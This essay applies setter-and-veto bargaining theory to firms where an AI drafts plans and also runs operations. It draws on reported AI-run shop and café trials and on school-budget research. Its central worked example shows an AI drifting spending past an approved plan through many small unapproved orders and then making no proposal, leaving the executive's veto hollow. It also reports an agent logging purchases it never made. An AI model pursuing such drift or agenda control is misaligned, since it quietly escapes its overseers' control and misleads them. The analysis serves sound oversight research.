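# Setter power when rejecting an AI's proposal leaves the AI running operations

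## AI-drafted plans, AI-run operations and the executive's veto

In a small number of firms, an AI system now drafts business plans, which a human executive approves or rejects. The same system also runs the business from day to day, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. If the executive rejects a plan, that stops only the plan, and the AI continues to run the business.

How well a veto protects an executive depends on what happens after she uses it, and when the AI runs operations, it shapes that outcome.

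The reasoning behind this comes from political economy. In the late 1970s Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a bargain in which one party writes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it, and showed that the proposer's power depends on what happens after a refusal. The theory is well established, but its application to AI-run firms is mostly inference, with some support from a few small experiments.

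### The firm that reinvests its cash

Suppose a firm must choose what share of its free cash (the money left after it pays its bills) to reinvest in expansion, from 0 to 100 percent. The executive wants 40 percent, while the AI aims for 80 percent in its plans. These are their ideal points, the policies they like best, and a policy suits each party less the further it is from that party's ideal point.

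The AI is the setter because it alone decides which proposal goes to a yes-or-no decision. The executive has a veto, meaning the right to reject a proposal but not to write another. This restriction is the take-it-or-leave-it rule. Scholars of legislatures also call it a closed rule, in contrast to an open rule, which allows amendments. The fallback is what happens if she says no. Much of the literature calls it the reversion point or the status quo, but "status quo" is a little misleading here because it suggests that things stay as they are, and they may not when an AI is running operations.

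Suppose the AI proposes that the firm reinvest 60, and the executive can veto the proposal. If a veto would leave the firm reinvesting 40, she gives up nothing by refusing, so she refuses. If it would leave the firm reinvesting 75, she has the same veto but signs, because she dislikes 60 less than 75.

Saying that the AI "prefers" 80 means only that its proposals and operating choices systematically favour heavier reinvestment. The cause may be its training, a growth target that someone set too high, or a goal of the system's own, but the executive faces the same choice in each case. Random mistakes do not count as a preference, because they do not push the firm in a consistent direction. If the AI aimed at 40, as the executive wishes, it would propose 40 and run the firm at 40, and she would have no reason to refuse.

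Human managers also hold both roles. A chief executive proposes a plan to the board and runs the company whatever the board decides. The problem may be worse with an AI, because a single system can handle purchasing, pricing, scheduling and reporting, while a human chief executive has to share that work with subordinates who have their own views and can talk to the board. At this stage, we can only guess how much difference this makes.

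### Shops, a café and some small online businesses

In the best-documented early case, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator and a few baskets of snacks, and Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real settings. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

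The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its discount codes are the example most relevant to vetoes. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost every customer worked at Anthropic. Claudius announced a plan to drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant customers' requests. That willingness is a preference in the thin sense used here. Nobody intended it, but Claudius's operating choices were consistently generous, and announcing a policy did not change that.

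*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a second phase went better, with newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash placed above Claudius. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. Claudius could not pay for goods itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase, which gave people a real veto over single orders but not over plans. The AI chief executive was a much weaker check. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Claudius once confused a vote on the chief executive's name with an election for the post and announced that a member of staff had won. The people overseeing the project had to take back control, which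 was easy because the business was only a few vending machines.

Andon Labs later opened a street-front shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna picked the brand, goods, prices, opening hours and staff. A reporter for Axios found that attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). SFist (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

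Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and a "Board" that Luna consults about broken tools or strategic doubts. An AI's description of its own independence is weak evidence. An SFGate reporter, whom Slashdot quoted in *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought that people still had to rubber-stamp everything. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, when the $100,000 was down to $60,000, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, next to an AI with a checklist.

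The dismissal of a worker in August 2026 comes nearest to a proposal and a veto. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so that it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to look up its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna was hardly a pure setter here, since the lab had raised the question. But consider what a refusal would have meant. The shop would have gone back to Luna's management, with the attendance policy as forgotten as before unless somebody at the lab kept watch. (That is an inference from the order of events; Stan does not describe the lab weighing a refusal.)

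*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that opened in mid-April 2026 and that Andon Labs put under the control of Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu even though no one had approved that change.

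Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeat orders to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Old orders dropped out of view, so Mona ordered again. These look like errors rather than evidence that the AI was pushing the firm towards a policy of its own, but they show that an AI in charge of operations can change what a firm does without any new decision by its owner. The café had still not turned a profit by November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

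In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) objected that the experiment affected people who had never agreed to take part. He pointed to suppliers who got emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona tried to undo an order, and to police who had to send back a seating application with a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. He wanted a person to check such actions before Mona took them. An executive who can only reject plans does not have that veto over operations.

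Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, has described businesses like these as having no human decision-makers at all, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewed dismissal two months later. He also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the AI does better when the operation is simpler. A trial at *Fortune* supported this. The purchasing agent, overloaded with simultaneous requests, recorded purchases it had not made, so anyone relying on its notes would have misjudged the situation. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

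The closest match to the running example is probably Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small online business and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with people keeping only legal and regulatory duties, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The human role was larger by November, when Skyfall's system, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses while a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions (Stanciuc, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, 2026). By Skyfall's own figures, one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue was 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess.

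In one incident from Skyfall, two of Steve's agents kept passing a website update back and forth, each treating it as the other's job. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disagreements. The change seems sensible, but it also altered how the businesses run from then on, regardless of which plans the owner later accepts or rejects.

Evidence from larger firms is thin. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, announced in October that it had become a "Self-Driving Company". Masad (2026) writes in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* that people define the goals and agents carry out the work, with boundaries for when to act and when to ask. He expects every Fortune 500 company to work this way by the end of 2030, though Replit sells the tools for doing so. In his description people choose the direction, so Replit has at most half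 of the arrangement, with AI running operations but no AI setter.

The clear cases are tiny, and most lose money. The same is true of businesses run by the strongest current models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours without human help. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show twelve sales across all fifteen businesses and losses of between $18 and $503 per business. Three days is a short time to judge any company. For the veto, though, profit matters less than how much the executive would lose if operations stopped. Andon Labs could close its café tomorrow and lose little, so it can refuse whatever Mona proposes. An executive whose firm could not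 run for a week without its AI would be in a much weaker position, but none of these experiments involves a firm nearly that dependent on its AI.

### RAND's model of agenda control

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle an outcome between them. Human agency erodes in three ways. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and in effect join the deciding groups. Under AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. In the model, the erosion ends when one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

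In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of these. Without casting a vote, the AI shapes the options that people see, and they never learn about the ones it left out. An executive who receives only plans for 60, 70 and 80 might not realise that a workable plan for 40 exists.

RAND's summary of the model and the interview both cover the AI's role as setter, which concerns the options that reach people. Neither addresses what happens when people reject an option, or who controls that outcome. Yet an executive can know exactly what is missing from the menu and still be unable to get it. She may be certain that she wants 40 and that the firm could do it, but this knowledge doesn't help her if rejecting the AI's proposal leaves the firm at 75 and she cannot write a plan of her own.

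An AI-run fallback also makes warning signs harder to interpret. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, but an executive who never rejects a plan may have an AI that shares her aims, or she may be accepting plans she dislikes because refusing would be worse. Counting who belongs to the decisive coalitions could be ambiguous in the same way. No plan passes without the executive's consent, so she belongs to every coalition that can adopt one, even if she consents only because the fallback is worse.

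## The setter model with a fixed fallback, and how it has been tested

In many American school districts, officials draft the annual budget and residents vote on it. If the residents vote no, the law limits what the district may spend instead. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) asked in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* how large a budget officials can get residents to approve under rules like these.

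Economists usually expected a vote to give the median voter what she wants. In a vote on spending, half of the electorate wants more than she does and half wants less. They expected this result because candidates compete. If two candidates each promise a budget, the one whose promise is closer to the median voter's ideal point wins, so both move towards it. A school board has no such rival, because it alone can put a budget on the ballot. If voters reject its budget as too large, they get the fallback rather than a smaller budget of their choice.

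### A school board that wants the largest budget

The setter in the model wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal took this idea from the economist William Niskanen, who argued in 1971 that government bureaus try to maximise their budgets and that government grows too large as a result. A setter may have unselfish reasons for wanting a large budget, as when a school superintendent believes that the town would be better off spending more on its schools.

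Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that amount. There is a single vote. Everyone takes part and votes for the outcome they prefer, and anyone who is indifferent votes yes. The setter knows every voter's preferences. The fallback comes from a rule, such as spending nothing or repeating last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal assume that this rule is "not subject to the setter's control". An AI that runs a firm's operations breaks that assumption, but the basic results are easier to follow if the assumption holds.

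These are strong simplifications. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Predictions about a real vote also depend on whether voters look ahead to later votes and on what each participant knows.

The main result is that a worse fallback never lowers the approved budget and often raises it. Suppose that, given the fallback, a voter would approve any budget between $800 and $1,200 per student. If the fallback becomes worse for her, she still approves all of those budgets, and perhaps some that she used to refuse. The same is true of every other voter, so any budget that could pass before can still pass, and the setter may now be able to pass a larger one.

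When the fallback and the proposal differ only in how much the district spends, the outcome depends on whether the fallback is below the median voter's ideal point. If it is, lowering the fallback further leads to an equal or larger approved budget. If it isn't, no larger budget can win a majority, and the setter does best to leave the fallback in place.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters may be better off when officials can levy some tax without asking them, though they admitted that this looked perverse. If every tax needs a vote, refusing the budget means no tax and no schools, and officials can use that prospect to win approval for a large budget.

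### One executive and one AI

The model is simpler for a firm with a single executive because there is no median voter to find. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) describes Romer and Rosenthal's framework in this form, as a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one veto player. Its examples include Congress and the President, and a search committee and the organisation it is hiring for, so the model has already been applied within organisations. Applying it to an AI setter is an inference, though the algebra stays the same.

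Write *e* for the executive's ideal point, *a* for the AI's ideal point, *q* for the fallback and *x* for the AI's proposal, with *a* greater than *e*. As in the example of the firm that reinvests its cash, each party loses one point for every point of distance from its ideal. (Romer and Rosenthal did not need preferences to be this regular, but the assumption gives an exact formula.)

The proposal would leave the executive |x − e| points from her ideal, and the fallback would leave her |q − e| points from it. She accepts if the proposal is at least as close:

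|x − e| ≤ |q − e|

The proposals that meet this condition make up her acceptance set, which runs from e − |q − e| to e + |q − e|, with her ideal point in the middle and the fallback at one end. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), the veto player applies the same test, accepting a proposal only if it is closer than the fallback is to the policy she expects to like best.

The AI then picks the proposal in the acceptance set that lies closest to its own ideal point. Since *a* is above *e*, it picks the top of the set, unless the top lies beyond *a*, in which case it simply proposes *a*. The outcome is

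x* = e + min(|q − e|, a − e)

The firm therefore ends up above the executive's ideal point by the distance from that ideal to the fallback, or by the gap between the two ideal points if that is smaller. Romer and Rosenthal found the same limit for a setter with an ideal budget of its own. If such a setter can pass a budget larger than its ideal, it can also pass its ideal, which it prefers.

With the executive at 40 and the AI at 80, the formula gives these results:

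| Fallback | Proposals she accepts | Outcome | Her distance from 40 | Points the AI gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 only | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

With the fallback of 20, the firm reinvests 20 percent of its free cash if the executive refuses, which is 20 points less than she wants. Reinvesting 60 percent is 20 points more than she wants, so she dislikes the two equally and would sign. She would refuse 61, so the AI proposes 60.

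As the fallback falls from 40 to 0, the outcome rises point for point from 40 to 80. At a fallback of 0, the AI already gets its ideal policy, so an even worse fallback would gain it nothing.

A fallback of 40 leaves the AI with no leverage at all, even under the take-it-or-leave-it rule, because refusing costs the executive nothing.

When the fallback lies between the two ideal points, the parties cannot agree to any change. At 60, the executive would welcome anything a little lower, which the AI will not propose, and the AI would welcome anything higher, which she will not sign, so the firm stays at 60. The AI gains nothing from its power to write proposals in this range, though it may already have most of what it wants.

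Fallbacks of 20 and 60 thus lead to the same policy. When the fallback is 20, the AI uses its position as setter to move the firm 40 points, whereas when the fallback is 60, it only has to wait for a refusal. An outsider who saw only the final reinvestment rate could not tell which had happened.

In every row of the table, the executive ends up exactly as far from 40 as the fallback would have left her, so the AI gets all the benefit of reaching an agreement. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) has the same result for a group that votes. If the setter knows what everyone wants, the decisive voter ends up no better off than under the status quo. She does better only if the fallback is so bad that she prefers even the setter's ideal policy. With a fallback of 100, for example, the AI would propose 80, its own ideal, and the executive would be 40 points from hers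 rather than 60.

An executive may also do better if the AI does not know exactly which plans she would refuse. In most of the cases that *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* examines, a voter with hidden preferences keeps some of the benefit, which economists call an information rent. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* finds that these rents can be large when an uncertain proposer offers a menu of options instead of a single plan. Keeping her limits private could be hard in a firm where the AI handles her correspondence and has a record of every plan she has turned down, but this is a guess about firms, not part of either model.

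### Old bridges and zero-base budgets

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. It must pull down the old bridge to build the new one, and residents will pay through a special charge. The department wants to spend as much as it can. If the old bridge is in a terrible state, a majority will approve a very expensive replacement, because the alternative is to keep using the old one. If the old bridge is in better condition, the largest budget that can pass is smaller. If it is good enough, voters will reject any replacement.

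A cost-benefit analysis would come out differently. As long as a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one, since the old one is coming down anyway. Yet the worse the old bridge, the more the voters approve. With the worst old bridges, all three voters in the example would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one they vote for, but only the department can put a bridge on the ballot. (A department that also maintained the old bridge would have a reason to neglect it, a possibility that the model leaves out.)

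The example also shows why the median voter can be a poor guide. The voter whose consent the department needs changes several times as the old bridge improves. Niskanen had treated the middle group as the one whose consent was needed, which Romer and Rosenthal thought misleading. This complication disappears when a single executive decides, because only her consent is needed.

Their discussion of zero-base budgeting is closer to something a firm might do. A 1976 US Senate bill would have made Congress review federal programmes from zero and reauthorise their spending at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to end programmes that had outlived their purpose. Most critics objected to the amount of work, or to letting the budget for defence or the courts fall to zero during a review.

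Romer and Rosenthal also objected that if rejecting the agency's budget leaves a programme with nothing, a majority that wants to keep the programme but shrink it may approve more than it wants to spend. The risk is greatest when committees are too busy to work out their own alternatives. They suggested that a fallback above zero would hold budgets down better for important programmes. They presented this as speculation beyond their formal model, and it assumes that the agency keeps control of proposals. A legislature that rewrote the budget itself could start from zero without the same danger.

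In the running example, an executive could fall into the same trap by ruling that the firm reinvests nothing until she approves a plan. If the fallback had been 30, her rule would lower it to 0 and raise the outcome from 50 to 80, even though she might think she was being strict.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its fallbacks varied for reasons that had little to do with present needs. A district's fallback was the amount it could levy each year without a vote, which the state derived from the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6 percent a year. Two districts with similar families and schools could therefore have very different fallbacks, and in many districts the amount was zero or close to it. If competition gave the median voter what she wanted, these differences should not have affected spending, whereas under the setter model, districts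 with low fallbacks should have spent more, other things being equal.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to the more realistic case where turnout is uncertain and the district can hold several votes in a year. In this case, a budget-maximising setter should start with a high proposal, accept some risk of losing, and lower the proposal with each new attempt.

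Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, summarize two findings that supported the model, both from the Oregon studies Romer and Rosenthal published in 1982. First, districts that held no referendum spent more than 99 percent of what they could levy without one. The model predicts this where the fallback is already above the median voter's ideal, because officials cannot pass a larger budget and do not want to pass a smaller one. The city of Portland was usually in this position. Second, districts whose fallback was too low to keep the schools open spent about 15 percent more per student than districts whose fallback was just high enough to avoid closure.

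In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) looked more closely at 111 Oregon districts in the 1971–72 school year. They allowed for family income, the local cost of an extra dollar of school spending, and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that the threat of closure applied when voters believed the fallback was below about $211 per student. Districts just below that level proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. The threat was credible because some Oregon districts had closed their schools for months after failing to pass a budget.

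These percentages compare districts on either side of the closure threshold and isolate the effect of the fallback, which matters most for a veto. They don't measure everything officials gained from controlling the agenda, because that would require knowing what each median voter wanted.

The full-information version of the model did worse. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, and would win by the narrowest margin, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Of these, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Officials were evidently misjudging their voters, and a moderate mistake was enough to lose the vote. Ladha and colleagues calculated that asking for $50 too much per student in an average district would lower the expected yes vote from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent.

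Officials also learned little from losing. After the 42 defeats, 16 districts put the same budget to voters again, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. Resubmitting the same budget may have been sensible. In a Michigan district that another researcher had surveyed, a budget lost and then passed unchanged because more women with school-age children voted the second time. When closure is near, the parents who would suffer most from it have more reason to vote, and some opponents may change their minds.

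Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. State aid averaged about $229 per student, and districts received it whether or not the budget passed. The model fit the data best when voters were assumed to overlook almost all of this money. If they did overlook it, they would have thought a no vote left the schools much poorer than it did, which would have helped the officials. I expect this kind of mistake to matter in other settings too, but the evidence that Oregon voters made it is mixed.

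*Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) studied Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. Large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas Ladha and colleagues had found that aid raised spending and left local taxes unchanged. The two studies agree about the fallback, since large districts in the 1980s still relied on low fallbacks and the implied threat of school closure to get more than the median voter wanted to spend.

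Until 1987, the fallback in Oregon was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept it at or above the district's spending in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. School boards still wrote the proposals, and voters could still only accept or refuse them. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) used this change to test the model again. This is a stronger test than comparing districts with each other, because districts with different fallbacks may also differ in unmeasured ways. The paper found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by pointing to the fallback.

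### Milder fallbacks in New York

New York gave voters a much better fallback. A district that lost its referendum could adopt a "contingency" budget, which paid for teachers, administrators and other ordinary expenses. This kept the schools open, though they might have to give up activities such as sports matches against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year, each of which had to hold at least one vote.

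They write the largest budget that a majority would accept as twice the median voter's ideal minus the fallback. This is the same formula used for the executive when the fallback is below her ideal, where twice 40 minus 20 is 60. If the fallback is close to what the median voter wants, the setter can gain only a little. In some districts the contingency budget may have been above the median voter's ideal, and officials there would have had no reason to avoid it. The researchers found no important difference in spending between districts that adopted contingency budgets and districts that passed their own, which is roughly what the model predicts when fallbacks are close to the median voter's ideal, some above it and some below.

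Voters rejected 142 of the 544 first proposals. Of the 120 districts that tried again, 65 succeeded, and 60 districts eventually ended up with a contingency budget. Support fell as proposed spending rose. In a typical district, a budget at the expected level was likely to pass with 53.4 percent of the vote, while one 11 percent higher would narrowly fail.

The size of the majorities gives some idea of how hard officials pushed for larger budgets. A setter who asks for as much as possible should win narrowly, because a comfortable majority means a larger budget could have passed. In districts with more than 6,000 pupils, the average yes vote on the first proposal was 49.9 percent, close to this prediction. In districts with fewer than 3,000 pupils it was 63.9 percent, which suggests that many small districts asked for much less than they could have got.

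There are at least two explanations. Officials in small districts may want to spend less, or may find it harder to ignore neighbours who follow the budget closely. Or voters in small districts may agree more, so that a moderate budget wins by a wide margin. Romer and colleagues thought that agreement among voters accounted for most of the effect of size, though their statistical fit was best when they allowed for both explanations and for differences in demand. They could not settle the matter, partly because they could measure the fallback only in districts that had used it.

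Second votes looked more consistent with budget-maximising officials, as the average yes vote was close to 50 percent in districts of every size. The researchers suggested that most districts that lost the first vote had officials who had decided to play "hardball". A board that had tried to give the median voter what she wanted but misjudged her should have been able to correct its proposal and win easily.

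As the small districts illustrate, the formula gives the most a setter can take, but a setter may want less than that. If an AI's ideal point were 45 instead of 80, a fallback of 0 would give an outcome of only 45, however much the executive feared a refusal.

### Agenda control in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the fallback and pays participants according to the outcome, so researchers know what the voters want. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) tested whether a setter could impose its favourite among the options that a committee preferred to the status quo. In one version the setter made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, in another it could try again after a refusal, and in a third the agenda was open to everyone. The setter knew what each outcome was worth to every member, while the other members knew only their own payoffs.

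With an open agenda, committees tended to choose what the median member wanted. When a setter controlled the agenda, the outcome moved in the setter's favour, but less than the model predicts. Setters offered the others noticeably more than the minimum needed to win their votes. Limiting setters to a single offer made no clear difference. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly on the agenda lets its holder bargain but not dictate. Miller and Moe made a related theoretical argument against Niskanen in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. Once legislators can bargain with a bureau, they argued, the bureau's wish for a larger budget does not necessarily produce too much government.

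The procedure may explain part of the shortfall. Eavey and Miller let participants talk and haggle at length, so members could form alliances against the setter, and an unpersuasive setter could do badly. Participants also had no chance to practise. But a similar pattern appears in the ultimatum game, a much simpler experiment in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject small offers, even though they would gain by accepting.

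Under the formula, a fallback of 20 leaves the executive indifferent to a proposal of 60, so she loses nothing by refusing it out of annoyance. A proposal of 55 would be 15 points from her ideal instead of 20, so refusing it would leave her 5 points farther from her ideal. A setter who is unsure of the executive's temper or exact preferences therefore has good reason to propose something closer to her ideal than 60.

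In *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, Lupia (1994) ran 160 elections with students at the California Institute of Technology. A setter could propose any policy from 0 to 999 against a known fallback, and each player's payoff fell as the outcome moved further from their ideal point. In 40 of the elections, voters saw the proposal before voting, which made the game equivalent to Romer and Rosenthal's. The setter called a vote in 38 of these, and the option that was better for the median voter won 35 times.

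In other elections, voters did not know what the setter had proposed. When they also learned nothing from the setter's decision to call a vote, the option that was better for the median voter won only 20 of 38 elections, barely better than chance, although voters had the same right to reject the proposal. They did much better when they knew the setter had paid a substantial fee to hold the election. A setter would pay that much only for a policy well away from the fallback, so voters whose ideal points lay near the fallback could safely vote no. With the higher of two fees, the better option won 16 of 17 elections.

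Hidden proposals also let setters be greedy by proposing their own ideal point without voters seeing it. In the first three rounds of the experiment, they did so in only 19 of 68 contested elections. Voters in those rounds learned their payoffs after each election and could punish a greedy setter at the next one. In a fourth round, Lupia withheld payoffs and results from voters until later, and the setter proposed her own ideal point in 13 of 14 elections. This suggests that fear of retaliation, more than a sense of fairness, had held setters back. The evidence is thin because one person played the setter throughout each round, so the fourth-round result comes from a single student, who also had better information about the voters than the earlier setters.

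An executive who deals with the same AI every week could retaliate in a similar way, by turning down plans she would otherwise accept. This might restrain the AI if its proposals respond to past refusals, but none of these experiments had an AI as setter.

In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) separated agenda control from expertise by varying both for a participant within the same committee setting. An official who knows more than the legislators can have influence even when they are free to write their own proposals. An AI that both drafts plans and keeps the firm's records would probably have both kinds of influence. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) added competing proposers to three-person committees and found that merely duplicating a bureau was not enough to bring the benefits expected from competition.

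In the laboratory and in Oregon, the setter had to take the fallback as given, but New York was less strict. School officials there kept running the schools after losing a vote, and the state defined contingency budgets flexibly. According to a state review that Romer and colleagues quote, years of legal interpretation had allowed districts to raise spending or taxes even after voters rejected their budgets. Officials do not seem to have exploited this much. Among districts that had passed a budget the previous year, those that went onto a contingency budget in 1975–76 spent slightly less on average, after inflation, than they had the year before.

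## How running operations moves the fallback towards the AI's preference

Oregon's law fixed what a school district could spend after a no vote, and officials had to accept that limit. No law fixes what happens after a firm rejects a proposal from the AI that runs its operations. The AI shapes that outcome through the orders, prices, schedules and contracts it chooses.

### Fifty small orders

Suppose the firm has $1 million of free cash each quarter. The last plan the executive approved puts 40 percent of it, or $400,000, into expansion. She also lets the AI place orders of up to $10,000 without asking, because she does not want to approve every small stock order.

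In the first quarter, the AI places five more expansion orders than planned, perhaps for shelving or storage space. They cost $50,000, so the firm reinvests 45 percent. The AI places ten extra orders in the second quarter, fifteen in the third and twenty in the fourth.

| Quarter | Extra orders | Share reinvested (the fallback) | Proposals she would accept | Her distance from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
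| Start | 0 | 40 | 40 only | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 35 to 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 30 to 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 25 to 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 60 | 20 |

Over the year, the firm spends $500,000 more on expansion than the plan provided, through fifty orders that needed nobody's signature. This is drift, which occurs when operations move away from the last approved policy without a new approval. The executive still has her veto, but she can use it only on proposals, and the AI has not made one. If it now proposed a plan and she rejected it, the firm would keep reinvesting 60.

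If the AI's discretion allows *d* points a quarter, the fallback after *t* quarters is

q = min(e + dt, a)

because the AI has no reason to go beyond its own ideal point. With *d* at 5, the fallback reaches 60 after four quarters and 80 after eight. Getting there takes no proposal, only time and some room for unapproved decisions. (The 5 points are an assumption for the example, not an estimate from any real firm.)

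The fallback stays at 40, the level in the approved plan, only if someone makes operations follow the plan after a refusal. Otherwise, 40 is the fallback only on paper, like the attendance policy that the AI shop manager Luna wrote and then lost track of. Some drift is also slow to undo. If the AI has taken a two-year lease on a warehouse, the firm may stay above 40 for some time after everyone has agreed to cut back.

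### The power to propose nothing

Once operations have reached 60, the AI does best to make no proposal. This fallback lies between the two sides' ideal points, so no other plan would be better for both.

Political scientists call the power to withhold a proposal "gatekeeping". Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed it in 1983 for legislative committees. If the full chamber can amend a committee's bill, it may rewrite the bill to suit the median member, so the committee sends no bill if it prefers the status quo to the rewritten version. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose plans the executive could amend, since she would change any plan it submitted to 40. Under the take-it-or-leave-it rule she cannot amend, but the AI still has nothing to gain from a proposal. A year without proposals may therefore look uneventful to her even though reinvestment has risen by half.

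*Gatekeeping* treats this power as one party's right to enforce the status quo, and finds it inferior to giving the same party an ordinary veto. To see why, suppose that, unlike in the running example, the AI's ideal point is 20, the fallback is 10, and the executive can write any plan she likes once the AI has raised the subject. She would choose her own ideal, 40, which is 20 points from the AI's ideal, while the fallback is only 10 points from the AI's ideal. So the AI never raises the subject, although both of them would prefer 25 to 10. If she could raise it herself and the AI could only veto, she would propose 30. The AI would be no worse off than at 10, and she would be 10 points from her ideal instead of 30.

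This makes it puzzling that any group would choose to have a gatekeeper. A firm might end up with one without choosing it, because only the AI has the time and data to draft a plan.

In the US House of Representatives, a majority of members can sign a discharge petition to pull a bill out of a committee that is holding it up. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) finds that committees stay powerful despite such procedures in large part because they get another chance to adjust the bill at the end of the process, when the two chambers settle their differences in a conference. An AI that runs operations also gets another chance, because it would still place the orders even if the executive managed to get a plan for 40 put in front of her and approved it.

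However, keeping quiet is not always the setter's best choice. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models a proposer and a veto player who may both lose their positions before a second round. A policy stays in force until both sides agree to replace it. One of the paper's examples is the Barnett formula, which Britain introduced in 1978 as a temporary way of adjusting public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and has used ever since.

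A proposer who expects to lose control of the agenda may make concessions early. Suppose that next year someone who wants to reinvest nothing will write the firm's plans. With the fallback still at 60, the executive would accept a cut all the way to 20. If the AI proposes 50 this year and she accepts, the fallback becomes 50, and the lowest plan she will accept next year is 30. If losses grow with the square of the distance from a party's ideal, as in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, the AI would do better to propose 50. If they grow only in proportion to distance, as in the running example, it would do equally well either way.

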